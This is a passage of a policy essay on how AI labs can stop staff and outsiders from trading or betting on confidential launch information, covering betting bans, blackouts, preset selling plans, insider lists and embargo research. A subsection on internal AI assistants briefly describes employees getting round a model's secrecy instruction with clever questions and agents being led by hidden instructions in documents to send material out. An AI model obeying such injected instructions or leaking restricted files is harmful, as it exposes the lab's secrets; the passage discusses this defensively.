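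An AI lab could easily copy the control room's basic records. One office could record when each secret came into existence, who is responsible for it and when it became public. It could bring in outside evaluators and reporters the way the bank brought in the fund manager, by asking for their agreement before telling them anything sensitive. Logs of who opened a file would also help, as they apparently did in the Google case.

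An AI lab would find it harder to decide when to start the record. A bank can start one when a client calls about a merger, but a release date takes shape over months of training runs, test results and delays. The lab would also have more people to record. A bank's other employees can do their jobs without hearing about a merger, whereas AI researchers learn a great deal from each other's unpublished results, and labs tend to share internal documents widely. A strict barrier around a new model could slow the work of improving it.

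A restricted list also works badly for event contracts. If a lab added "released by 13 December" to the list in the first week of December, every employee would learn that something was about to happen. If the lab waited for the announcement, as the bank did with Birch, the ban would be nearly useless because the outcome would already be known. A standing ban on all contracts about the lab would not reveal upcoming events.

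Banks can also see much more of their staff's trading than a lab can see of its employees' bets on Polymarket. Many bank employees need a licence, so misconduct can end their careers in the industry, as it did Passi's, but an engineer fired by one lab can apply to another.

No regulator routinely inspects a lab's controls on inside information. The SEC can investigate suspicious trades in Anthropic's shares, but it doesn't send inspectors to check who can open the launch plans, as it might at a broker. A lab can hire outsiders to test its controls instead. If they had an ordinary employee's account and a day to look for the next release date, they would soon find a flaw like the shared passwords at Virtu.

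## Which trading and betting rules should lab staff follow?

A lab should ban its staff from betting on AI companies and their products, even if they have no inside information, and from using confidential information to trade or bet on anything else. The first rule is easy to enforce because the lab only has to show that someone placed a bet. The second covers trades in shares and crypto-assets, which a betting ban would not stop. Staff also need rules for selling the lab's own shares, since many of them own a lot and will want to sell some.

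### What employers have done so far

In early 2026, few employers had rules that mentioned prediction markets. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports on an enquiry sent to more than 100 companies, banks, law firms, hedge funds and public relations firms. Google had no comment. United Airlines pointed to its general ban on employees using their position for personal gain, which would cover winnings from a bet.

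OpenAI was an exception. According to Semafor, it had recently updated its policy to clearly ban staff from betting on confidential information on platforms like Polymarket and Kalshi before it dismissed the employee who broke the rule. The employee may have placed the bets before the update.

Many older policies arguably cover betting already. Lawyer Matthew Gehl said in Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026) that one could "kind of squint and read" them that way, but he thought it better to be explicit. Another lawyer, Scott Kimpel, predicted in the same article that most companies would not act until there was a serious enforcement case. Prosecutors charged the Google engineer nine days after the article was published.

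Apple added prediction markets to its insider trading policy in the autumn. Staff may still bet, but they may not use confidential information about Apple or its suppliers, manufacturers and partners. According to iTouch.hu's *Apple új tiltása az előrejelző piacokra vonatkozóan* (2026), the policy also covers contractors, consultants, and relatives who live with staff or depend on them financially. The ban applies even where securities law does not (*Apple Bans Staff Using Secrets On Prediction Markets*, 2026), so Apple can punish a bet without waiting for courts to decide whether event contracts are swaps.

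Some Wall Street banks have gone further. In July, Reuters reported that Goldman Sachs had banned staff from event contracts on financial markets and politics that could create real or perceived conflicts of interest. Staff may still bet on sports and entertainment. Bank of America restricts contracts on companies, the economy and financial services. JPMorgan Chase has a narrower rule that bans trading on confidential information, including in prediction markets. The Reuters report, carried in Allwork.Space's *Wall Street Banks Crack Down On Employee Betting In Prediction Markets* (2026), relies mostly on unnamed sources. Cohen's *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms* (2026) reports that investment advisers and hedge funds were considering their own policies at the time.

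### Four possible betting rules

A lab could choose any of these rules, which run from the narrowest to the widest. The wording is illustrative.

| Rule | Possible wording | Employers with a similar rule |
|---|---|---|
| No use of confidential information | "Do not trade or bet on confidential information from your work, or give it to anyone who might." | OpenAI, Apple, JPMorgan |
| No bets on the employer | "Do not hold an event contract whose outcome depends on the lab's decisions, products, staff, finances or data." | Seagate, Smith & Wesson |
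| No bets on the AI industry | "Do not hold an event contract about any AI company, model, benchmark or AI regulation." | Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, for finance |
| No prediction markets | "Do not hold any event contract." | None of those named here |

Honest staff lose nothing under the narrowest rule, since they have no right to profit from the lab's secrets. The rule applies to every market, including future ones. But staff have to judge for themselves whether what they know is confidential, and a lab that suspects someone of breaking the rule has to work out what that person knew.

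Some companies ban all bets on themselves. The data storage company Seagate forbids "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject". The gunmaker Smith & Wesson bans any position in a prediction market, event contract or similar instrument connected to the company, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*.

If Google had used Seagate's wording, its engineer could have argued that a contract on whether Pope Leo would be the most-searched person was about the Pope rather than Google. Arguing that the contract had no connection to Google would be much harder, because Google compiled the rankings. A lab should therefore define the ban by what determines the outcome, not by whose name appears in the question.

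Honest staff lose very little from a ban on betting on their employer, because they have few ways to beat the market on the lab's launches without using inside information. In the spring, Polymarket and Kalshi also barred employees from contracts tied to their employers, so the ban mostly repeats what staff agree to when they open an account. In June, Kalshi announced that it would require employment information for some bets (Washenko, 2026, *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*).

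An industry-wide ban would prevent some bets that look harmless but could exploit inside information. Suppose a contract pays out if Google has the top-ranked AI model at the end of the month. An Anthropic engineer who knows that Anthropic will release a better model next week has inside information about that contract, even though it mentions only Google. Lab staff may also hear about rivals' plans from suppliers, outside evaluators, or friends at other labs.

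Under this ban, a researcher who is good at forecasting AI progress from public papers would have to give up bets that she could win fairly. But staff would still have plenty to bet on, because company and financial contracts together make up only about 1% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to Bloomberg Law, and AI contracts are only part of that.

Banning staff from prediction markets altogether would be the simplest rule to explain, but it would also stop an engineer from betting $20 on a football match, which has nothing to do with the lab. Its main extra benefit would be covering unusual cases, such as an employee who learns of a coming government decision in a confidential briefing, but the rule against using confidential information already covers those.

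### Would these rules have barred the known trades?

The table shows how the rules apply to the cases described earlier, assuming the allegations are true where no court has ruled. It leaves out the dismissed OpenAI employee because OpenAI hasn't said which contracts that person traded.

| Trades | No use of confidential information | No bets on the employer | No prediction markets | Ban on trading clients' and partners' securities |
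|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer's bets on search rankings | Barred | Barred if the rule covers Google's data | Barred | Allowed |
| MrBeast editor's bets on videos | Barred | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Bets on KPMG's audit clients, if an employee placed them | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Barred if the rule covers event contracts |
| Robinhood engineers' crypto futures | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless the list includes the coins |
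| Volkswagen engineers' trades in Rivian shares | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

Only the narrowest rule, a ban on misusing confidential information, would have barred every trade. A total ban on prediction markets would still have allowed the trades in Rivian shares and crypto futures. But several of these people were already bound by a rule against misusing confidential information and traded anyway. A wider rule helps mainly by making misconduct easier to recognise and prove.

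### Should the ban depend on what someone knew?

Suppose an OpenAI engineer bets $2,000 that a model will be released by 13 December, and wins. Under a narrow rule, OpenAI has to show that she knew something confidential about the date. She may reply that outsiders were making the same bet because of hints on social media. OpenAI would have a good case if she had opened the launch calendar the day before she bet, but it might have no evidence if a colleague had mentioned the date over lunch.

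A bright-line rule applies regardless of what a person knew, so it avoids this argument. OpenAI would only have to show that the account was the employee's. The rule would also protect an honest engineer from suspicion, since she wouldn't be in the market when someone else's well-timed bet made the news.

Supporters of narrow rules can reply that most bets by lab staff do no harm. A cleaner at the lab may know no more about the next launch than a stranger, and a ban would punish her for betting even though she did nothing wrong. A ban also does little against determined insiders, who can bet through an anonymous wallet or tip off a friend. If employees see a rule as pointless, they may take the lab's other rules less seriously.

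These are good reasons not to ban all betting, but they are less persuasive for bets on the lab itself. An engineer who has bet on a launch date has a personal interest in that date even if she learned nothing confidential. Goldman's rule refers to real or perceived conflicts of interest for a similar reason. A lab's internal discussions also reach many people whose job titles don't suggest they would hear them.

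The arguments for and against an industry-wide ban are more evenly balanced. The choice depends on how often staff know things that affect contracts about other labs, which nobody has measured. I would favour the ban for AI because staff would give up few bets and a lab's own news is hard to separate from its rivals' news. A lab that finds this too strict could limit the ban to people with access to unreleased models or test results.

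### Trading other companies' shares

Gibson Dunn's *Survey of S&P 100 Insider Trading Policies in Year One* (2025) found that 97% of the policies filed by the largest US companies ban staff from trading another company's shares while holding inside information about it. Only about a fifth of those policies name competitors, and about a fifth specifically address shadow trading.

An AI lab needs broader wording, because its products can move the shares of companies it has no relationship with. Thomson Reuters shares fell after Anthropic's Cowork plug-ins came out, although Thomson Reuters was not an Anthropic supplier. The lab's policy could forbid trading the securities of "any company whose price the information could affect". Some of the surveyed policies already use similar language. Broad wording also avoids the argument in the *Panuwat* appeal over which companies a policy covered.

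A lab could also keep a restricted list of its main suppliers, customers, partners and rivals, whose shares staff may not trade without permission. The list should change rarely, since a new entry could reveal an upcoming deal or product.

Such a list could be expensive for staff. An Anthropic employee might have to avoid Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, which make up a large part of many people's savings. The lab should therefore exempt diversified funds. If one company makes up 8% of a fund, a 5% rise in its shares adds only 0.4% to the fund's value, so the exemption gives insiders little to exploit. New staff should be able to keep shares from a previous employer, and to sell them with approval.

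### Approvals, blackouts and holding periods

Pre-clearance means staff must get their employer's approval before making a personal trade. Nearly all the policies Gibson Dunn studied require it of some people, but 30% limit it to directors and the most senior officers. At an AI lab, a junior engineer may know more about the next model than a director, so access to secrets is a better basis for the requirement than rank.

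Refusing to approve a trade can reveal inside information. If the lab normally approves trades within an hour but refuses one in a chip maker's shares, the applicant will guess that a deal is near. Compliance staff can refuse without giving a reason, but this hides the deal only if they also refuse some requests when nothing is happening. For staff who know the most, it may be simpler to allow trading only in funds.

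A blackout period is a time when named staff may not trade, usually before an announcement. Wilson Sonsini's *Insider Trading Policies*, a survey of 145 large Silicon Valley companies, found that quarterly blackouts most often start two weeks before the quarter ends. They usually end one or two trading days after the company publishes its results. If a quarter ends on 31 December and the company reports on 28 January, staff might be unable to trade from 17 December until 1 February. They would then have about six weeks to trade before the next blackout.

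These dates suit companies whose most important secrets are their quarterly results. A lab may launch a model or sign a chip deal at any time, including during an open period. Almost all of the S&P 100 policies (95%) let the company impose extra blackouts when needed. A lab could impose one on the people who already know about a launch and tell them to keep the blackout itself secret.

A minimum holding period stops staff from selling soon after they buy. Suppose an employee buys a supplier's shares before a secret order becomes public, and the news raises the price by 10%. If she must hold the shares for another 21 trading days, and they usually move by 3% a day, their price will typically rise or fall by about 14% in that time. She still expects to profit, but she can no longer be confident of it.

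Holding periods don't work for event contracts, because an insider can buy a deadline contract and wait for it to pay out without selling. A lab could forbid contracts that end within 30 days, but it would be easier to ban contracts on AI.

Labs can also require staff to disclose their accounts. According to Intelligize, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to ask people in sensitive roles for their prediction-market accounts, and to extend pre-clearance and blackouts to those platforms. A lab would need to ask about crypto wallets too. A dishonest employee may leave one out, but hiding an account would itself break the rules, so the lab could punish that without proving what the employee knew.

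### Do blackouts and approvals change behaviour?

The best evidence concerns executives who trade their own company's shares. *Corporate Policies Restricting Trading by Insiders* (Bettis, Coles and Lemmon, 2000) found that 78% of the companies studied had blackout periods, and that insiders traded much less during them. The gap between buying and selling prices was also about 8.5% narrower during blackouts, which suggests that market makers were less worried about trading against insiders.

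Requiring a company's chief lawyer to approve trades seems to help too. Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, found that insiders made substantially smaller trading profits at companies with this requirement. They also found that trades made during restricted periods were generally more profitable than others. Some executives were evidently breaking their company's rules, and those trades were the most important to prevent.

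Companies that require a lawyer's approval may also be more careful in other ways, so the approval may not account for the whole effect. Executives must also report their trades publicly, which makes a breach easy to spot, whereas an engineer who bets through an anonymous wallet doesn't face that scrutiny. Neither study covers event contracts.

### How preset selling plans work

A 10b5-1 plan gives staff a defence against insider-trading charges if they adopt it while they have no inside information. The plan must set the amount, price and date of each trade, or a formula for determining them, and staff can't influence the trades afterwards.

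Suppose an engineer adopts a plan on 1 March to sell 500 shares at the start of each month. Ordinary employees must wait 30 days before the first sale, so she can first sell in April. In May she learns that the next model will be late. The June sale can still go ahead, because she decided on it before she knew. If she changes the number of shares, the law treats this as a new plan, so she would have to be free of inside information and wait another 30 days.

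Directors and senior officers must wait 90 days after adopting a plan before trading under it, or until two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter in which they adopted it, whichever is later, up to 120 days. The SEC introduced these cooling-off periods in December 2022 because an executive could previously adopt a plan just before bad news and sell almost at once.

The plans leave a loophole. If the engineer learns good news instead, she can cancel her plan and keep her shares. US law generally punishes trading on inside information but not deciding against a trade, although she could lose the defence for earlier sales if she cancels repeatedly. A lab can close much of the loophole by requiring approval for cancellations.

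Lab staff may struggle to find a time when they can adopt a plan, because a researcher who works on unreleased models may always know something important. A lab could open a short enrolment period after a major launch or quarterly results, once its lawyers have checked that few important secrets remain. Researchers who still had inside information would have to wait for the next period.

### What Anthropic considered and what it told investors

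In July 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic might require all its employees to sell shares through 10b5-1 plans after it goes public. Mehraj, covering the report for Reuters, wrote that discussions were continuing and no decision was known. Such a requirement would be very unusual. Gibson Dunn found that only 8% of S&P 100 policies require even directors or designated officers to trade only through these plans, and another 5% encourage it.

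Anthropic's reasons were partly cultural. According to 董, in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, chief executive Dario Amodei addresses staff at length twice a month, and the company wanted information to keep flowing freely after it listed. The more staff know, the harder it is to find a period when they can all trade safely. Preset plans would also spread out their sales, so that employees didn't push down the share price by all selling at once.

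This would take away staff's control over when they sell. Suppose the engineer in the example planned to sell 500 shares, expecting a price of $83 and a total of $41,500. If the price had fallen to $60 by the sale date, she would receive $30,000, unless her plan set a minimum price. She also couldn't sell more shares at short notice to buy a house.

The 10 November version of Anthropic's prospectus allowed non-founder directors and officers, along with current and former employees and consultants, to sell up to 316 million shares from the first trading day. Sales were capped at 10% of the group's locked-up securities and subject to other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The 316 million shares were worth about $26 billion at the final price of $83 each. Additional restricted shares could become eligible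 for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date.

These limits don't specify whether staff must use preset plans, and they don't permit insider trading. Even if the limits allowed an employee to sell on 19 November, she couldn't do so while aware of an important secret unless a valid preset plan covered the sale. Because of the 30-day wait, she would have had to adopt that plan by about 20 October.

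Whatever Anthropic decided, a 10b5-1 plan governs only sales of shares. As Intelligize points out, it would not stop an employee from betting on a release date on Kalshi.

### Contractors, families and people who leave

Rules that cover only employees would miss many people who know a lab's secrets. In Wilson Sonsini's survey, 88% of policies also cover service providers, such as contractors and consultants, and 97% cover family members. Among the S&P 100, 72% cover contractors, consultants or other outsiders.

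A lab can't impose rules on an employee's husband, who has signed no agreement with it. But it can make the employee responsible for trades by people who live with her or depend on her for money, as Apple's policy does. Holding her responsible is reasonable for bets on the lab, which a household can easily avoid. Requiring her husband to get approval for every share he buys would be far more intrusive, especially if his own job involves trading.

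Labs should put trading and betting rules in contractors' contracts and match the rules to what each contractor knows. An evaluator who has tested an unreleased model should accept the same betting ban as employees. For a contractor who only repairs the air conditioning, a ban on using confidential information is probably enough.

Trading policies usually continue to apply to former employees until they no longer have inside information, according to Wilson Sonsini. A fixed period would be clearer for a lab. The lab could ban departing staff from betting on it for six months, since most release dates will be public by then, and remind them that they still can't bet using information that stays secret longer.

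Gifts of shares need a rule as well. An employee who gives shares to charity just before bad news could claim a tax deduction based on the price before it fell. In the SEC's view, some gifts can break insider-trading law, and 97% of S&P 100 policies address gifts.

### Punishments and their legal limits

Taking back an employee's winnings is not enough to deter insider betting. Suppose an engineer can make $40,000 from a bet and has a 5% chance of being caught. If the lab only takes back the winnings, she still expects to make $38,000. If she would also lose $1 million in unvested shares, which she has been promised but doesn't yet own, she expects to lose $12,000. Many lab employees have large amounts of unvested stock, so losing it through dismissal can be a severe penalty even without a fine.

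Under Goldman's policy, staff may have to give up gains from prohibited trades and could be dismissed for repeated violations, according to a report carried by Allwork.Space. A lab might likewise use a range of penalties, such as a warning for a first $20 bet by someone who didn't know the rule and dismissal for anyone who used confidential information. Unvested shares usually lapse when an employee leaves, but taking back vested shares requires a clear term in the share agreement, and wage laws may limit it.

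Some places also limit an employer's power over what staff do in their own time. New York law protects lawful recreational activities outside work, except those that create a material conflict of interest involving the employer's secrets or business. That exception should let a lab ban staff from betting on the lab but might not let it ban football bets, though a court would first have to decide whether betting for money counts as recreation.

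Asking staff to disclose their accounts raises privacy problems, especially in Europe. Under EU and UK data protection law, a lab must show that it needs the records it collects and that the intrusion is proportionate. It can't safely rely on consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Asking staff working on a launch for records of their AI-related bets would be easier to justify than asking every employee for a complete betting history.

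## How can a lab limit who knows before an announcement?

A lab can hide a release date from nearly all its staff with little disruption, because most of them can do their jobs without it. More people need to see test results, since researchers use them to improve the model and safety staff use them to judge whether it is fit to release. The release date should therefore have the tightest information barrier. Experience with official economic statistics suggests that giving fewer people early access reduces suspicious trading before an announcement.

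### One release, from 60 days before

Suppose a lab with 3,000 staff is preparing to release a model, code-named Heron, on Thursday 10 December. The lab treats the date, the benchmark scores and the public name as separate secrets and keeps an insider list for each. The head counts in this table are illustrative.

| Days before release | What happens | People who know the date or planned period | People who know the scores | People who know the public name |
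|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Leaders choose a two-week period | 8 | 120 | 0 |
| 30 | Outside evaluators start testing | 20 | 160 | 5 |
| 14 | Writers and designers prepare the launch | 35 | 200 | 40 |
| 6 | Leaders fix the day | 60 | 210 | 70 |
| 1 | Reporters and partners get the details | 160 | 300 | 170 |
| 0 | The lab publishes everything at once | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |

Sixty days before the release, eight people, including the chief executive and the heads of safety and computing, agree to aim for 7 to 18 December. The lab opens the date list that day, before choosing an exact date, because anyone who knows the planned period can already bet on "released by 31 December". The release manager, one of the eight, keeps the list. Each entry records a person's name and employer, what they learned, when they learned it and why they needed it. The 120 researchers who train and test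 Heron already know its latest scores, so they go on the scores list.

A month later, the outside evaluators receive the model under its code name, with a deadline for their report but no launch date. The computing team learns that it must keep a certain number of chips free from 1 December to early January. Only its planners need to know which part of that period matters. Five people choose the public name and check that nobody else owns it.

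Two weeks before the release, writers and designers join the lists of people allowed to know the scores and the name. They draft the announcement with a blank for the date. On Friday 4 December, the leaders review the final safety results and set the release for the following Thursday. The release manager then gives the date to the engineers who will be on duty and to the heads of sales and customer support.

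At 10 a.m. on the 10th, the lab publishes the announcement and the release manager closes the lists. If the leaders had postponed the launch, the date list would have stayed open because the delay would also have been secret.

The lab's systems also log everyone who opens, copies or prints the launch calendar, the score tables or the draft announcement. Investigators in a later inquiry may need these logs to find out who actually looked at the files, since the lists only record who was supposed to know.

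Nobody knows what share of people would misuse a launch date if they knew it. If the share were one in 1,000 and people acted independently, the chance that at least one of 160 people would misuse the date would be 1 − 0.999^160, or about 15%. If all 3,000 staff could read the launch calendar, it would be about 95%. In the Heron plan, 100 of the 160 people also have only a day to use the date after learning it.

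### Keeping the date apart from the work

Need-to-know access means telling people a secret only if they can't do their current task without it. A lab should close its launch calendar to everyone by default and end each person's access when they leave the project.

Heron's computing team reserves chips for more than a month instead of a few days, so that staff can't infer the release date from the reservation. Test reports should also leave out the schedule, so that researchers can discuss them freely without learning when the model will be released.

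A lab can set the exact launch date late, so that insiders have less valuable information until then. If a share of "released by 13 December" costs 20 cents, someone who knows that the launch is on the 10th expects to make 80 cents on it. If they know only that the launch will fall on one of the ten weekdays from 7 to 18 December, all equally likely, their expected profit drops to 30 cents, and they have a 50% chance of losing the whole stake. Setting the date late doesn't help with a contract on "released by 18 December", because anyone who knows the planned period can already predict the outcome.

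A lab could pick the announcement date at random from several days when everything is ready. Nobody would know the date until that morning, but engineers and partners would have to stand by for longer.

Alternatively, the lab could announce the date as soon as it sets it. Statistical agencies publish their release dates well in advance and keep only the figures secret. This would give the lab's rivals a few days' notice, but staff could no longer profit from knowing the date.

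The lab should also publish the facts everywhere at the same moment, including its website, its app and its cloud partners' catalogues. If the model's name appears in a partner's price list at nine and the announcement comes at ten, alert traders get an hour's head start. The lab should keep drafts behind a login until the announcement, which would have prevented the Mythos leak in March.

If a secret gets out anyway, the lab should be ready to publish early, because waiting for the planned hour gives more people time to trade on the leak. EU law requires listed companies that have delayed announcing inside information to publish it once they can no longer keep it confidential.

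### What happened when officials and reporters saw statistics early

Governments have long given reporters economic news before its release so that the reporters can write accurate stories. The reporters usually work in a locked room and agree to an embargo. *Can information be locked up?* (Bernile, Hu and Tang, 2016) looked for trading on leaks during the embargoes before the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate announcements.

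They studied 126 announcements from September 1997 to June 2013. In 25 cases, the Fed's new target differed from the rate implied by futures prices by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Leaked news would have been most valuable before these surprises. The researchers assumed that each embargo lasted 30 minutes, and measured whether traders were mainly buying or selling futures on the S&P 500:

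order imbalance = (purchases − sales) ÷ (purchases + sales)

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so a trade counted as a purchase if the buyer seemed to have started it. If buyers started $54.7 million of trades and sellers started $45.3 million, the imbalance would be 9.4%.

During the embargo, the imbalance between buy and sell orders in the direction of the coming surprise was 8.4 percentage points larger than before unsurprising announcements, or 9.4 points larger when measured in dollars. The usual imbalance in this market is below 1%. The researchers found no such pattern in the half hour before the embargo began. Skilled forecasters would have had little reason to wait for the embargo, since the market was easier to trade in beforehand.

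Bernile and colleagues could not tell who had leaked the news, if anyone had. They note that Fed insiders might have timed their own trades to look like leaks from the press. They estimated the total profit at between $4.5 million and $210.5 million. They got the lower figure by counting only the excess orders as informed, and the higher one by assuming that informed traders were on the winning side of every trade.

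The finding is based on few events. Only six of the 25 surprises were bad news for shares, and the researchers found no unusual selling before those. Another common way of measuring surprises left just four, too few for a statistically significant result. They also found no suspicious trading before official figures on jobs, prices and economic growth, although low trading volume early in the morning could have hidden some.

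*Price Drift Before US Macroeconomic News* (2017) found the problem to be more widespread. Before nine of 20 important US announcements, prices began moving in the right direction about half an hour early, and these early moves made up roughly 40% of the total move. Either leaks or good forecasting could explain them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes a study in which careful analysis of public information plausibly explained early price moves.

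A policy change in Britain is a better test of whether giving fewer people early access helps. Until July 2017, ministers, their advisers and other officials could see many economic statistics 24 hours early. The number of people with early access to GDP figures had grown from about 10 in 2006 to around 50 by 2015. The UK's statistics office and the Bank of England then ended the practice, with rare exceptions.

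Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, compared movements in the pound before and after the change. Under the old policy, the pound started moving before the release of three of the four official statistics that affected it. On average, about 42% of the total move came in about the half hour before release. After July 2017, the early movement shrank and the reaction at release grew.

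Because the study compares the same statistics under two policies, differences between one statistic and another can't explain the result. Other changes in the market for pounds, such as those after the Brexit vote, might explain some of it. It is also odd that people with a day's notice would wait until the last half hour to trade, though waiting reduces the risk that other news will move the pound first. The reform removed nearly everyone from the list at once, so it can't show what cutting it from 50 people to 10 would have done.

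Research of this kind helped bring about the reform. According to a case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, *Wall Street Journal* reporters applied the researchers' method to UK and German data, and the resulting coverage led both countries' statistical offices to change their policies.

Britain kept its locked rooms for reporters. Kurov and colleagues describe problems with the US Labor Department's rooms. One person used a phone during an embargo, and news organisations installed equipment that officials couldn't check. News agencies could also send figures to high-speed traders at the moment of release, before most people could load the department's website. The department closed the rooms in May 2020.

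Publishing sooner leaves less time for a leak. The Adam Smith Institute's *Appeal to Cabinet Office over government data leaks grabs headlines* contrasts the old British system with American practice, in which agencies typically released data less than 24 hours after completing it. A courier took an early copy to the White House for the president and one economic adviser. An AI lab can't release a model the day after it finishes testing, but it can wait until testing is done to choose the release date.

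### Costs to research, safety review and criticism

Keeping test results from researchers can slow their work. If Heron's team finds that a training method fails, another team that can't see the result may spend weeks trying the same method. The lab can share that finding without sharing Heron's overall scores. It can also tell more to staff who accept a betting ban and tighter limits on trading, such as the preset selling plans that Anthropic considered.

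Safety reviewers should be among the first people on every list of those told about a launch. A reviewer who doesn't know the planned launch period can't tell whether a three-week test will finish in time, and one who first hears of the launch a week beforehand will find it hard to argue for a delay. In the Heron plan, the head of safety knows the period from the start and should be able to add reviewers without asking the launch team. Setting the exact date late may help reviewers, because the lab hasn't yet promised anyone a particular day.

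Criticism from people outside the project is harder to preserve. An engineer who used to investigate fraud might notice a danger that the reviewers missed, but only if she knows what Heron can do. The lab could give all staff a summary of the model's dangerous abilities without the date. But the summary might itself be inside information, as the Mythos draft was, so staff who read it could not trade the shares it might affect.

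Managers might also be tempted to leave a known critic off the list. An employee who is refused access should therefore be able to appeal to someone outside the launch team, and the lab should record refusals. A confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop staff from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, and the lab should tell them so when they join a list.

### AI assistants that search company documents

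An internal AI assistant can undo all these access limits. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches the company's documents, messages and calendars for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. If the search runs through an account that can read everything, the results may include the launch calendar. Telling the model to keep the date secret is a weak defence, because an employee may get round the instruction with a cleverly worded question.

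The safer design searches with the employee's own permissions. Before any text reaches the model, the software checks who is asking and drops every file that person couldn't open, so the model can't reveal their contents. The check has to use current permissions, or someone who left the launch team on Monday might still get its files on Tuesday.

This doesn't stop the assistant from combining clues. An employee who asks "When is Heron coming out?" may have permission to read a duty rota for 10 December, a catering order for the same evening and a half-written support page. She would probably never have found all three herself, but the assistant can find them in seconds. The launch team should restrict such files too. Before each launch, somebody with an ordinary account should ask the assistant for the date in a few dozen ways, and the team should restrict any files that reveal it.

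Assistants also create new documents. If a member of the launch team asks for a summary of the plan and the assistant saves it in a shared folder, everyone with access to the folder can read it, including people who can't open the plan. A summary, meeting transcript or stored memory should keep the strictest access limits of any document that went into it. In a group chat, the assistant should use only files that every member may open. If only three of a channel's 50 members know the launch date, the assistant's answer to one of them mustn't reveal it to the other 47.

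AI agents that work unattended often have broader access than any one employee, so each should have its own account that can open only the files its task requires. Agents should also be blocked from sending material outside the company without approval, because instructions hidden in a document or email can cause them to do so. The people who maintain the lab's AI agents and assistants may be able to read the questions executives ask, so some of them belong on the insider list.

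If a lab trains a model on its internal documents, file permissions no longer help, because the model can't reliably keep what it learned from one file separate from what it learned from another. Launch plans should therefore stay out of the training data. The launch team can have a separate assistant that searches only launch files.

### Evaluators, partners and reporters

Outsiders need different pieces of the secret, and few of them need the date.

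| Outsiders | What they need early | What the lab can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators and government testers | The model, earlier safety results and a deadline | The launch date and public name |
| Cloud partners | The computing capacity required and a broad period | The exact date until shortly before launch |
| Leaderboard operators | Access to the model under a code name | The launch date and public name |
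| Customers in early access | The model and its known faults | The date and the full test results |
| Reporters | The announcement and time to ask questions | Everything until they accept an embargo |

Each firm should name the people who will have access, and those people should accept the lab's betting ban before they receive anything. Government testers may already be legally required to keep the information secret, but the lab should still record whom it told.

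If a lab withholds the launch date from evaluators, it may launch before they finish. Their contract should therefore guarantee a minimum testing period and specify what happens if they find a serious problem on the last day.

A lab can easily overlook leaderboard operators, who rank models by test results or users' votes. Some event contracts pay according to which company's model ranks first, so an operator's staff may know the outcome before it becomes public. Testing on a public site can also reveal an upcoming launch. In spring 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on one such site under a name that included "gpt2-chatbot", and many users guessed whose model it was.

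Early customers learn a good deal about a model by using it. If the lab then asks one of them for a quotation for the announcement, that customer can guess that the launch is close. The lab could instead collect quotations weeks ahead, at a point when it would ask for them regardless of the launch date, so that customers couldn't infer the date from the request.

Reporters could read the announcement in a supervised room, or on a website that blocks downloads, for a few hours before publication. Those who want to test the model properly will need longer. The lab could give them the model under its code name and wait until last to tell them the announcement date.

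### Bankers and former staff

Anthropic had difficulty controlling a large group of outsiders in its share sale. Wang and Vinn (2026) report in *Exclusive-Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* that the company told some of its 22 banks to put only four bankers each on the deal, all of them senior. Their sources were unnamed people familiar with the sale, one of whom thought Anthropic feared leaks and said the banks found a way around the limit. Anthropic declined to comment. Even if all 22 banks had followed such a rule, 88 bankers would have worked on the sale.

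Anthropic also asked senior officers at some banks to sign documents that barred core members of the deal team from working with rivals, including OpenAI, Cursor, DeepSeek and Hugging Face, for six months after the listing. At least one banker declined to sign. The restriction covered individual bankers, so the banks could still serve those companies with other staff. A restriction like this may keep Anthropic's plans from its competitors, but it wouldn't stop a banker from tipping a friend.

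Most of the banks had to read documents on a platform called NetRoadshow, which logged who looked at which page, marked each copy with the banker's name and blocked saving. Details kept appearing in the press, though they may not have come from bankers. *Reuters* had described a draft of the prospectus nearly four weeks before it became public. The platform also didn't protect documents sent outside it. According to Dina, a law firm sent the banks a PDF with the wrong price range the night before marketing began, then asked them to ignore it.

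Former staff can be valuable to investors because they remember unreleased work and know how to interpret small clues. Expert networks, firms that arrange paid calls between investors and specialists, make such people easy to find. Through one such network, Mathew Martoma, who managed money at the hedge fund SAC Capital, met Sidney Gilman, a doctor who helped oversee the trial of an Alzheimer's drug. In 2008, Gilman gave him the trial's disappointing results. SAC gained about $275 million in profits and avoided losses, and a jury convicted Martoma in 2014.

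On the day an employee leaves, a lab can close their work accounts and remind them in writing which secrets they still hold. Where local law allows, their exit agreement could forbid paid advice to investors about the lab for six months, the same length as the betting ban suggested earlier. The agreement should leave them free to criticise the lab's safety record in public, as long as they don't sell its secrets.

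## How can a lab detect and investigate misuse?

A lab can usually work out who knew a secret from its access logs and insider lists. It can rarely prove on its own who traded on that information, because exchanges and brokers hold the trading records and a lab has no power to demand them.

### From temptation to act

Since 2001, CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied people who misuse their access at work. By 2021 it had collected more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the person or found them liable (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes the stages CERT uses to explain how someone gets from a grievance or a temptation to an act. Most of these stages fit theft or sabotage better than trading on inside information.

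| Stage | Someone who steals or sabotages | Someone who trades |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | Earlier rule-breaking, or ties to a rival | Earlier rule-breaking, or friends who trade |
| Stress | Often a dismissal, a resignation or a grievance | Perhaps debt, perhaps nothing |
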